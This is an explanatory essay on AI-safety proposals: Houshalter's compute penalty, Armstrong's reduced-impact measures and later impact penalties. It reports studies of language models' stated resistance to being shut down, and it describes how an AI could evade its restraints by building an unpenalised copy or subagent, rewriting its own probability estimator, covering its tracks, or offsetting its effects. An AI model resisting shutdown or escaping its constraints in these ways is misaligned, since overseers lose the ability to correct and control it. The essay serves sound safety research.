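# "Summoning the Least Powerful Genie" and Stuart Armstrong's reduced-impact AI

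## The September 2015 post: an AI penalised for the computing it uses

*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* is a short essay on AI safety that a user named Houshalter posted on 16 September 2015 to LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and the dangers of advanced AI. It responds to a series of proposals by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at the University of Oxford, for reduced-impact AI, which would do its task while changing the rest of the world little. Armstrong's designs use an impact penalty, a deduction for how far the AI makes the world depart from a baseline, such as the world in which it did nothing. Houshalter thought this elaborate and suggested a compute penalty instead, a deduction for the time or computing the AI spends on finding a plan, which gives it a reason to be no cleverer than its task requires.

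### Wishes, maximisers and satisficers

The genie in the title is a machine that grants a wish as worded and ignores what the wisher meant. An AI could meet the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the internet, as Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) point out, or "cure this person's cancer" by killing the patient along with the cancer cells. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* divided genies into those that do what the wisher ought to have wished for, those for which no wish is safe, and those without much power or intelligence. Houshalter proposes getting a weak genie on purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word more narrowly, for an AI that carries out limited tasks on request. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that such an AI need not be as powerful as possible to do these tasks.

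Most of the worry concerns maximisers, which are agents that always pick the action with the highest expected score on their goal. In the stock example, a powerful maximiser told to make paperclips will turn everything within reach into paperclips. Capping the goal helps less than one might expect. A maximiser with the goal of owning 10,080 clips can never be completely certain that it has them, so it can always raise its expected score a little by recounting them, getting a better sensor or making spares.

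An obvious fix is a satisficer, an agent that is content with any action whose expected score reaches a set level. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post of 2011, Armstrong describes one that scores a point per paperclip and has a target of 9. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten clips, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and it can stop. Armstrong then argues that this contentment may not last if the agent can rewrite itself. For any goal U,

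E[U, given an agent that maximises U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U],

because a maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target therefore has another way of reaching it, which is to become a maximiser and leave the strategy to that. If the strategy is hard and the rewriting is easy, the rewriting is the natural choice.

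A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer whose target is 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns the 9 down. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so before the toss her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, short of her target. As a maximiser she would turn down the 9 and take the 10, which would raise her expected total to ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

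Sally's case is contrived, and other commenters found a weakness in the general argument. A satisficer that already expects to meet its target gains nothing by its own measure if it changes. Becoming a maximiser is only one of many acceptable actions, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify which one the agent takes. This doesn't make the agent safe, since some of those actions are dreadful. One commenter suggested that people usually want satisfaction quickly. The reply was that they should then say so, and call the agent a maximiser of the inverse of the time until satisfaction. Four years later, Houshalter proposed an agent very close to this one.

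### How the compute penalty works

Houshalter begins by asking why anyone should build a superintelligence and then restrain it, when an AI at or slightly above human level would be useful enough. One suggested use was to have it generate ideas for making AI safe. People control the hardware and can give the AI slower processors, less memory or a smaller neural network. But nobody knows how much computing a given problem needs, or how far above human level an AI becomes dangerous. One could run the AI repeatedly, with more computing each time, until it solves the problem. The compute penalty has roughly the same effect within a single run.

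The penalty is part of the AI's utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, and depends on the AI solving the problem. Without that condition, the AI could minimise the penalty by not thinking at all. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* uses one example for the rest of its discussion.

The task has to be one that a plan can pass or fail, such as "come up with a plan to collect 10,080 paperclips". It can't be to collect as many paperclips as possible, because no plan would count as a pass. A separate AI with unlimited computing reads each candidate plan and returns the probability that the plan will succeed. Houshalter regards this predictor as safe because it has no goals and takes no actions.

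The main AI writes the plans. If it were told to find the plan with the highest chance of success, it would use all the computing it could get, perhaps rewrite its own code until it was thousands of times more intelligent than a human, and produce a scheme for nanotechnology with a 99.99% chance of working. Houshalter instead tells it to minimise the time it takes to reach a plan with a 90% chance of success. Let t(p) be the time at which the AI arrives at plan p, and q(p) the predictor's estimate of the plan's chance of success. A maximiser picks the plan with the largest q(p), whereas Houshalter's AI picks the plan with the smallest t(p) among those with q(p) ≥ 0.9. This rule also specifies which acceptable plan to choose, which the definition of a satisficer leaves open.

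Under this rule, the AI benefits from improving itself only if doing so saves more time than it takes. It also has no reason to recount or make spare clips, because it earns no credit for anything above 90%. Houshalter adds that one could also penalise memory or disk space, as well as the length of the plan, so that the plan could not contain a blueprint for nanotechnology. Houshalter concedes that the AI will still look for loopholes in its task, and that the penalty only limits how much power it uses to search for them.

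### Three plans for 10,080 paperclips

A small example with invented numbers shows what the rule selects. Suppose the AI's search would turn up three plans.

| Plan | Found after | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Order the clips from a supplier | 40 seconds | 93% |
| Hijack a paperclip factory | 15 seconds | 92% |
| Build nanotechnology that makes clips | 3 hours | 99.99% |

The maximiser picks nanotechnology. A satisficer with a threshold of 90% could pick any of the three plans. The least powerful genie hijacks the factory, because it reaches that plan 25 seconds before it would think of using a supplier.

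The rule rewards plans that are quick to find, and such plans can still do a great deal of harm. A real AI might well think of a supplier first, in which case the penalty would give the answer everyone wants, but the rule doesn't guarantee this. The penalty does reliably exclude the three-hour plan, which is useful if the worst outcomes all need long thought.

The optional penalty on length can change the result, but whether it does depends on details that would be unwise to rely on. Suppose the order takes 200 words to write down and the hijacking takes 300, and each word adds the same penalty as w seconds of search. The total penalty is then 40 + 200w for the order and 15 + 300w for the hijacking, so the order has the lower penalty once w exceeds 0.25. If the AI can describe the hijacking in 200 words or fewer, the hijacking has the lower penalty whatever the value of w.

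### Objections from the comments

One commenter asked how anybody could know that the fastest plan was the safest, since this AI might produce unsafe plans faster than safe ones. Another added that if the AI judged simple ideas unlikely to reach 90%, it could skip them and go straight to complicated ones. Houshalter answered that a weaker intelligence could have come up with plans that take little computing, and that weaker intelligences, including humans, do not frighten us the way a superintelligence does. Houshalter called skipping ahead a feature, because the AI should use as much computing as the problem needs.

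The first answer has some force, but it assumes that the AI is weak when the penalty begins to apply. A compute penalty counts the AI's search but not what it already knows. An AI that learned to break into computers during training can use that skill in its first second of planning without being penalised for it. A commenter on *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* made a related complaint, that limits on time and resources make an AI efficient and weaken it only by accident.

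Another question was how the AI could know how long a plan would take to design before designing it. Houshalter replied that it has to estimate, much as an engineer knows that a certain kind of machine is possible long before working out the specification.

The longest argument was about the predictor. One commenter wrote that if its goal is to predict as accurately as it can, its best move is to take over the world and use all available computing power for prediction. Houshalter denied that it has a goal in that sense, and pointed to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis against the data and updates on the evidence. It only makes predictions. The commenter objected that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable and that any approximation would benefit from more computing power. Houshalter replied that benefiting from computing power is different from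 acting to obtain it, and that ordinary machine learning already produces approximations that only predict.

That seems right about the predictors of 2015. It is harder to say whether it holds for a predictor able to judge a superintelligence's plans, and Houshalter conceded that a good enough approximation might need an AI with goals of its own, which someone would then have to control. Houshalter also called the separate predictor redundant, since the main AI could rely on its own estimates. But an AI penalised for the computing it uses gains by judging its own plans hastily, so its estimate of "90%" may be unreliable. The thread did not discuss this problem.

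### The copy without the penalty

Houshalter raised the most damaging objection in the post itself, which is that the AI might offer as its "plan" a slightly modified copy of its own source code with the compute penalty removed. If the AI found this fourth plan, "run this program", after 5 seconds and it had a 99% chance of success, it would beat the three plans above.

Houshalter answered that the plan would also have to obtain a computer to run the copy on and get the copy to care about paperclips, which is itself a hard problem. A penalty on length would rule out the copy unless the AI's code was very short. Houshalter also noted that humans cannot read their own source code, and that people could likewise deny the AI access to its code. It would then have to reinvent AI from scratch, which would take a great deal of time.

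A commenter wrote, "This is the subagent problem again". A subagent is another agent that the first one builds or recruits, and it need not share the first one's restrictions. Armstrong published *The subagent problem is really hard* on 18 September, two days after Houshalter's post. It treats a limit on computer cycles as one case of a general problem. An AI programmed to achieve X within a set number of cycles can comply by creating a subagent that pursues X without the limit, if it can build the subagent within its allowance. An AI can get around limits on energy in the same way. A satisficer can satisfice by creating a maximiser, and an AI confined to a box can stay there while it plans an unconfined copy of itself.

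A ban on subagents would need a reliable definition of a subagent, and Armstrong could not find one. A subagent might be a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that communicate now and then. Armstrong's best attempt was "a reactive intelligence with planning abilities", but an AI under that ban would build something that was not reactive in the sense the ban specified. *Tackling the subagent problem*, from January 2016, argues that an imperfect definition of a subagent is an excuse to create one that skirts the definition. Armstrong thought reduced impact was a more promising defence, because an impact penalty limits the influence an AI has through its subagents as well as directly.

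In the comments under Armstrong's post, Houshalter observed that humans are powerful minds but have so far found it very hard to make subagents, and suggested that one could perhaps keep an AI in the same position. Armstrong replied that humans would be considerably better at it if they could copy their brains and modify them at will. Houshalter then suggested hiding the source code, perhaps by building the AI in specialised hardware. Armstrong granted that this was possible but called it one more point of failure. The AI might deduce things about itself by watching how it runs, and a world that has built one AI has plenty of tools for building another. The last point is the hardest to answer, because Houshalter's defence requires that building an AI be hard for the AI in question, and it becomes easier with every tool that people publish.

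### Later relatives

Linda Linsefors, another AI safety researcher, later proposed penalising elapsed time instead of thinking time. The AI chooses what to do and a time T at which to stop. It maximises U(T) − λT, where U is a score for the state of the world at T, bounded between Umin and Umax, and λ is the penalty per unit of time. Because U is bounded, the AI never gains by running longer than (Umax − Umin)/λ. If U lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per hour, that limit is 100 hours. Linsefors preferred physical time to computer cycles because time still passes when the AI delegates work, and because the penalty then covers carrying out a plan as well as finding it.

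This closes part of Houshalter's loophole. As one reply pointed out, the AI would still have an incentive to build a powerful subagent that finishes the job almost immediately. Linsefors also expected trouble after T, because an AI slightly unsure whether T has passed would keep acting for the sake of the increasingly unlikely worlds in which it has not. Side effects that nobody tried to specify also remain possible, since the time penalty mainly stops the AI from pursuing a flawed goal too hard.

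*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, another later essay, explains better than Houshalter did why penalising an AI for computing should moderate its behaviour. Suppose a machine sells tickets, each bearing a random number between 0 and 1, and pays the player the highest number drawn. If tickets are free, the player should keep drawing forever. If each ticket costs c and the best so far is x, another ticket raises the expected payout by (1 − x)²/2, so the player should stop once x reaches 1 − √(2c). That means stopping at 0.8 if the price is 0.02, and at 0.6 if it is 0.08. Similarly, a maximiser that searches through plans and is penalised for the computing it uses behaves like a satisficer, with a threshold that falls as the penalty rises.

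The essay hopefully suggests that the AI will probably miss the delegation loophole at the first step if most good-enough plans involve no delegation. The penalty still applies at that point, so the AI takes the first good-enough plan it finds. But the chance of escape accumulates over repeated steps. If it is 1% at each step, the AI has a 63% chance of having escaped after 100 steps, and once free of the penalty it maximises again. Partial escapes increase the risk, because the AI searches harder for the remaining gaps when the penalty is weaker.

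Aspiration-based designs replace maximising with a target. The agent must make its expected total equal the target, whereas a satisficer would accept anything above it. If one action yields 3 apples, another yields 6 and the target is 4, the agent takes the first with probability two thirds and the second with probability one third. An agent with a correct model of its world can always hit a target between the lowest and highest expected totals it can achieve. The method is no safer than the actions it mixes. An agent with a target for the global mean temperature could meet it by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Usually only one or a few policies maximise a score, but many can hit a target, so the designer can choose among those using further criteria, such as limited impact.

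A 2026 theorem gives the general intuition behind the least powerful genie some support. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that pursues a proxy, an imperfect version of what its designer wants. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent of this kind brings about catastrophe, while random behaviour is harmless. Then they restrain it. The agent picks a probability distribution P over policies so as to maximise

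λ × (expected proxy score) − D(P‖P₀),

where P₀ spreads its choices evenly over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far P departs from P₀, and λ sets how hard the agent optimises. However little information the proxy carries about the designer's wishes, some proxy and some value of λ above zero give better results than ignorance does, so long as the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in their true worth. The theorem does not tell a designer how to find that proxy or that λ. It also restrains a different thing from Houshalter's penalty. Hijacking a factory would cost this agent dearly however fast it had the idea, because random behaviour almost never hijacks a factory.

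Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets researchers vary that reasoning and observe the effects. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closest to Houshalter's mechanism. It trains a small model on a reward that combines a safety score with a penalty on the length of the reasoning. However, each prompt sets that length, from 0 to 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and the model does not look for the shortest reasoning it can manage.

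Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied how long models reasoned without changing their training. They asked questions such as how the models felt about being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As the reasoning grew longer, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%, the direction Houshalter would have predicted. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek R1, and most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends. The study also measured attitudes the models stated rather than plans they carried out.

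*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern. The open model gpt-oss-20b showed almost half as much bias towards its own survival at its high reasoning setting as at its low one. In another test, removing a model's reasoning raised the rate of self-preserving answers from 41.6% to 85.6%. Part of this may be an artefact, since longer reasoning sometimes led models to identify the situation as a test.

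The most relevant measurement of side effects comes from software. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on reports of bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to change nothing. The model left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low thinking effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error of about seven points. Changing the prompt made a larger difference than any change in thinking effort.

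## Armstrong's reduced-impact designs, 2012 to 2017

Houshalter's penalty applies to the search for a plan, so a destructive plan incurs very little penalty if it is quick to find. Armstrong had already spent three years on ways to penalise the destruction itself. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015), which they put online in 2017, gives the fullest account of that work and draws together ideas from Armstrong's LessWrong posts.

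The usual way to make a goal like "cure this person's cancer" safe is to add conditions, such as not killing or imprisoning anyone. The list of conditions has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful and finds more ways to do harm. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to avoid needing such a list by designing an AI that changes very little, since it should then do little harm even if its goal is badly chosen.

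### The penalty and the baseline

The AI maximises

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The task score needs an upper limit that the AI can get close to fairly easily. Otherwise a large enough gain in u could pay for any amount of impact. Armstrong's example in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) is an AI that scores a point per paperclip up to a thousand and nothing for any more.

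The baseline is the world in which the AI never turns on. To make that a definite event, the designers send the "on" signal down a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI can compare its forecast of the world given X with its forecast given ¬X. The designers can make ¬X as unlikely as they like, since a forecast conditional on ¬X doesn't depend on how probable ¬X is.

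This leaves two problems. If the AI failed to start, its builders would presumably try again, and the baseline would then contain a working AI. Armstrong and Levinstein refer to other techniques for making the AI ignore this possibility. If the AI started in front of the press, the world would differ from the baseline before the AI had done anything. The AI therefore works in a sealed room, which is meant to hide whether it is running, not to contain it. In *Reduced impact AI* (2013), Armstrong has the designers overwrite the AI's mind after an hour and shake the room vigorously.

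### Three definitions of R

Everything an AI does moves particles about, and the differences spread. An exact description of a world also includes whether the AI is running in it, so every such world has probability zero under one of the two conditions, X or ¬X, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts is infinite. A usable R has to ignore most differences and count the important ones.

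One way is coarse graining, which sorts worlds into groups and ignores differences within a group. Armstrong suggested in 2012 doing this with "twenty (million) questions", a huge set of measurements such as every country's GDP, the sewage pumped through each city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. By 2015 the millions had become billions, and the examples included the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter. If V(w) is the full list of readings in world w, then

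R = max over w of |P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X)|.

This is the largest change that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any one set of readings. The readings need not matter in themselves. An AI that already controlled the world could set them all to any values, but Armstrong hoped that it could not gain that control without disturbing some of them.

The probabilities are the AI's own forecasts, so effects it cannot foresee do not raise R. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Having apricots instead of biscuits leads the voter to change sides, which decides the result. The AI could not have foreseen this, so its forecast for the election is the same either way and R stays low.

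*Reduced impact AI* takes a different approach, based on detection. If a very thorough search in 50 years' time finds no evidence that a certain Mr Y ever existed, Mr Y probably had very little impact. The AI estimates what such a search would find if an idealised version of itself, with almost unlimited time and memory, carried it out. The searcher sees S, a slightly blurred record of every particle in a slice of the future 50 years ahead. With B as the background knowledge from before the AI was turned on, the penalty is the AI's estimate of

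P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B).

A ratio near 1 means that the AI has left no trace. A perfect searcher might always find some trace, however, so the 2015 version gives it a random share ρ of the record, written g(ρ), and measures how large that share has to be:

R is the smallest ρ at which the expected value of P(g(ρ) | X, B) / P(g(ρ) | ¬X, B), or of its inverse, exceeds 10.

Detecting a conspicuous AI might take only 1% of the record, while detecting a discreet one might take 80%. The printed formula gives the discreet AI the larger penalty, so it must contain a mistake. Replacing ρ with 1 − ρ would penalize the conspicuous AI more, as Armstrong and Levinstein intend.

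The remaining definition grew out of another idea in the 2012 post, that whether someone built the AI should matter less than other facts about the world. If a superintelligence is about to take over, its existence matters far more than the name of the next US president. Armstrong and Levinstein measure importance with a large set 𝒰 of other utility functions:

R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and F of |E(u′ | F, X) − E(u′ | F, ¬X)|,

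where F is any collection of further facts. However one scores the world, and whatever else one knows about it, learning that the AI was on should barely change the expected score. Attainable utility preservation, a later measure, has a similar form.

Someone has to choose 𝒰, and it can't contain every possible utility function. Armstrong explains why in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* (2019), using an AI with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, a red or a blue light, and the fourth either turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Under a utility function that treats a yellow light as an unimaginable disaster, starting the war is the low-impact choice. One commenter thought that a capable AI would probably not consider such a function reasonable. Armstrong replied that someone still has to define "reasonable". By then he thought this was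 much harder than the rest of the problem, mainly because many attempts had failed. Defining "reasonable" should still be easier than fully specifying human values, because people who disagree about morality mostly agree that a low-impact robot should avoid breaking the vases in a room and ignore the air currents.

### How much weight to give the penalty

An invented example shows how μ works. Suppose that coarse graining leaves only four kinds of future, all equally likely if the AI stays off. The AI can do nothing, follow a mild plan or follow a drastic one.

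| Plan | Task score u | Probabilities of the four futures | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0.6 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.6 − 0.01μ |
| Drastic | 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.72 | 1 − 0.72μ |

The AI prefers the drastic plan to the mild one when 1 − 0.72μ > 0.6 − 0.01μ, which means when μ is below 0.4/0.71, or about 0.56. Between that value and 60, it prefers the mild plan. Above 60, the mild plan's penalty exceeds its benefit, so the AI does nothing.

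Designers could look for a safe μ by starting with a huge value and lowering it until the AI did something. The safe range in the example is wide, from 0.56 to 60, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the real range may be tiny. The designers might lower μ a million times with no result, and the next step might take the AI past the useful plans to the dangerous ones. In the example, raising the mild plan's R from 0.01 to 0.4 shrinks the safe range to between 1.25 and 1.5. If R is 0.432 or higher, there is no safe range, and lowering μ takes the AI directly from doing nothing to the drastic plan.

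The mild plan could easily have a high R, because people would report and discuss the mere fact that the AI had done something, and this could affect economic policy and the future of AI research. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the central failure of tuning μ, since there may be no action that is both useful and low in impact. A commenter on the 2013 post objected that an AI that expects its designers to keep lowering the weight has a reason to do nothing until they have lowered it far enough. Armstrong thought it was possible to block that kind of bargaining between successive versions of the AI.

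Taking the maximum also has a weakness that an example with only four futures doesn't show. Suppose the baseline spreads its probability evenly over a million groups of worlds, and a catastrophic plan spreads it evenly over a different million. No group's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is 0.000001, although the two sets of futures have nothing in common. Adding up the differences, as Armstrong considered doing in 2012, gives 2, the highest possible total. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could work as well, and with billions of variables one seems necessary.

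### Getting useful work out of it

Some small jobs need no special arrangement. If a constant stream of paperclips runs through the AI's room and nobody counts them carefully, the AI can add a few and no one will ever be able to tell. For larger jobs, Armstrong looked for ways to permit one effect and penalise the rest.

The simplest is an output channel that the penalty ignores. In the 2013 post, a comet is heading for Earth and people have built a laser that could vaporise it, but they need an AI to work out where to aim. If O is the AI's message, the coarse-grained penalty becomes

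R = max over w of |P(V(w) | X, O) − P(V(w) | ¬X, O)|.

The AI can now save the planet through its message without a penalty, but is still penalized for anything else it does. The comparison only makes sense if the same message is possible when the AI is off, so in that case random fluctuations in a gas type it out. Daniel Dewey, another researcher, noticed that anyone who saw a coherent message would conclude that the AI had come on in some other way. Armstrong therefore specified that only the gas produced the message.

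This requires the AI to take a very strange hypothesis seriously. One commenter put the chance of noise producing a given 100-byte message at about 1 in 10²⁴¹, and suspected that the AI would find an alien prank or a simulation more likely. It might then keep its impact low in a world quite unlike ours. The commenter suggested asking for very short answers, perhaps one bit at a time.

The message itself can also do harm. Another commenter suggested that the AI could aim the laser to shrink the comet and drop it on a city. Armstrong agreed that the channel was intrinsically unsafe. The design is meant to make it the only unsafe part, and other precautions have to deal with it.

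Armstrong and Levinstein also consider having a chatbot or a human write the message if the AI stays off, so that a coherent message is no longer a surprise. But a low-impact AI would then imitate the chatbot perfectly and do nothing more. They avoid this by conditioning on a later announcement of success. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random process picks one if the AI is off. A year later, if the chosen stock has beaten all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The AI has to keep the world in which it picked the winner close to the world in which a random pick won. A random pick wins one time in a thousand, so the second world is unusual only because the pick was lucky.

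Making the announcement the AI's goal would be dangerous, because the AI could bring it about by other means. In this design, the announcement only selects the baseline. It must not be too improbable without the AI, so the method suits prizes that people might have won by chance. This requirement probably excludes most discoveries for which anyone would want a superintelligence.

In April 2015, Armstrong's post *high impact from low impact* proposed splitting the job of aiming a laser at an asteroid between two AIs, called Alice and Bob in the paper. Alice supplies the x-coordinate, and her goals concern only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no y-coordinate, so giving the right x-coordinate changes very little. The same applies to Bob, who supplies the y-coordinate. When both are on, the laser receives both correct coordinates and destroys the asteroid.

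Most tasks are harder to split between two AIs, but a commenter found a way to do it for any yes-or-no question. One AI says whether the question has the same answer as a second, inconsequential question that humans can't solve. The other AI answers the second question, and humans learn nothing from either reply alone.

Alice can be almost certain that Bob is on and still give those worlds no weight, so the scheme doesn't depend on outwitting a superintelligence, as several readers thought. A better objection was that Alice plans for a world in which the asteroid hits. It could, for example, start a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware and sell only to people who wouldn't want their money back before the impact. None of this would count against Alice, but the effects would remain after the asteroid missed.

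Armstrong's April post also mentioned another flaw, which he took up eleven days later in *high impact from low impact continued*. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The suggested fix is to require that a superintelligent observer could not tell from Alice's output that it mattered whether Bob was on or off. The robot would then have to behave the same way in both cases, and Alice has already made it safe in one of them. Armstrong presented this as a promising idea that still had flaws to fix. The scheme also fails if the AIs can move around and see each other working.

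When Armstrong announced the paper in *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the example needed reduced impact. An AI that only does mathematics could solve the problem safely if it were given a formal model of the laser and the asteroid. Without that model, the AI would have to work out the physics itself, and a "correct" x-coordinate might affect the world through an unintended mechanism.

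### Objections and replies

Yudkowsky made the best-known objection in a comment on the 2012 post. Small disturbances grow, so an AI with a vast penalty for changing the world might use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and push the world back towards the baseline. It seemed to him that an AI minimising a huge penalty over the whole world would exert a great deal of power.

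Paul Christiano, whom Armstrong thanks at the start of the post, answered that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, the AI will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1. In the example with four futures, setting μ to 10 gives the drastic plan a penalty of 7.2. The designers need a measure that assigns massive nanotechnology a penalty above 1, and assigns some useful action a penalty below the value of the task.

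Yudkowsky replied with a story in which someone asks the AI whether a certain program ever halts, and the answer "yes" makes that person sneeze. The sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida, so the AI breaks out and destroys Florida in the most hurricane-like way it can. Christiano answered that the penalty depends on what the AI believes, and that one sneeze would not change the AI's estimate of the hurricane's probability because so many random events contribute to a hurricane.

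That seems right about hurricanes, but another commenter gave an example that doesn't involve chaos. In it, the answer "yes" completes a proof that leads to a new energy technology, and the AI can foresee this. Refusing to answer would reveal even more. Doing nothing is therefore no longer safe, and the AI has a large, predictable impact to undo.

Christiano's remedy was to count only effects outside the box within the next hour, destroy everything in the box except the answer, and read the answer after the hour ended. Someone then asked whether the short horizon and the destroyed computer provided all the safety and the impact measure added nothing. Christiano accepted much of this. He had only wanted to show that butterfly effects were not the obstacle, and he doubted that Armstrong's more ambitious version was possible.

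A different complaint about the 2013 design was that a sufficiently advanced AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year tidying up before the slice. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to recreate the art and engineering of those 49 years and create people with false memories of that time. It would also have to catch up with light that had already left Earth, which is impossible, or surround the solar system with mirrors and then hide the mirrors. Extending the slice over a longer period would make the cover-up even harder. The commenter wondered whether the AI could choose its laser coordinates so that the comet broke up into a dust cloud and hid the Earth. This is far-fetched, but it shows how the exempt channel could weaken the rest of the penalty.

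Armstrong and Levinstein raise two more problems themselves. R is not a utility function over states of the world, because the AI calculates it with its own probability estimates. If the AI rewrites the part of itself that makes those estimates, it may change what R means. Arguably, an AI committed to low impact would ensure that its later versions had at least as low an impact, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not find this fully reassuring. They recommend defining the estimator abstractly rather than as "the output of that box over there", because the AI can tamper with a box. They also cite a more general argument that an agent will try to change any goal that is not a utility function. Armstrong planned to study what such goals turn into.

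The other problem is that many low-impact AIs may have a large impact together. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they describe this as a patch. They add that patching an idea stops "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be well before it is safe. Armstrong had also noticed a version of the problem with two AIs that back each other up. Each can reason that if it did nothing, the other would do the whole job, so its own impact is close to zero.

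Yudkowsky's 2016 entry on low impact in Arbital describes Armstrong's suggestions as "mostly shot down", though still better than staring blankly at the problem. Some of its criticisms apply to the switched-off baseline. If an AI cures cancer, fewer people die than if it had stayed off, so the penalty gives it a reason to kill enough people to bring the death rate back up. Exempting everything that follows from the cure would prevent this, but it would also exempt the damage from a cure that replicates and consumes the biosphere. To separate good consequences from bad ones, the designers would need the account of human values that reduced impact was supposed to let them avoid. Yudkowsky still saw a more modest use for a reliable impact measure, which could identify a plan's large effects so that the operators could decide on each one.

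## Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, 2018 to 2020

Armstrong and Levinstein could test their designs only by argument, because their penalties need an AI that can forecast the whole world. Few people took the idea further at first. In 2019, Matthew Barnett surveyed the first five years of published work and had four papers to discuss, including Armstrong's own. Research then picked up, mainly because of relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), two impact measures that a learning agent could compute for itself. Both measure what the agent could still do in the world, so they don't need a list of readings like the air pressure in Dhaka. Victoria Krakovna, who developed relative reachability at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the idea of impact hadn't felt grounded to her until she could see what a measure did in a specific example.

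Her examples were gridworlds, toy worlds made of squares in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes the state of the world, acts and receives a reward, and over thousands of attempts it learns which behaviour earns the most. An impact penalty changes the reward to

r − β·d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets how heavily the departure counts, like Armstrong's μ. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated the choice of s′ and the choice of d as separate problems, and found that a bad choice of either one produces its own kind of bad behaviour.

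### Three baselines

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, which is the obvious choice, can give the agent a reason to prevent changes it has nothing to do with. In a gridworld called Sushi, the agent's task is only to walk to a goal square, while a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that tries to keep its starting options open has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

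Armstrong's baseline, the world in which the agent did nothing, solves the problem because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But it can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good its task did. In another gridworld, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the baseline world, the agent takes it off, collects the reward and puts it back on the belt. Yudkowsky's AI that cures cancer and then restores the death rate has the same incentive.

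At each step, the stepwise baseline compares acting now with doing nothing now, given everything the agent has already done. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

This creates a difficulty with delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling at the next step, and doing nothing will not save it. The agent therefore has to look ahead when it lets go, comparing a future in which it drops the vase and then waits with one in which it only waits. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. For a self-driving car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so spilling coffee over the seats would not add to the penalty.

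### Relative reachability

A simple choice for d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. For example, an agent making an omelette has to break some eggs, and after that it could set fire to the kitchen without increasing its penalty. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called this the "what the hell effect".

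Relative reachability instead considers every state the agent might want to reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. The discount γ is at most 1. When it is below 1, distant states count as less reachable. When it equals 1, R is simply the probability of ever getting there. The penalty is

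d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. This is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and the max means that states which have become easier to reach count as zero. Breaking a second vase puts more states out of reach, so the penalty keeps growing.

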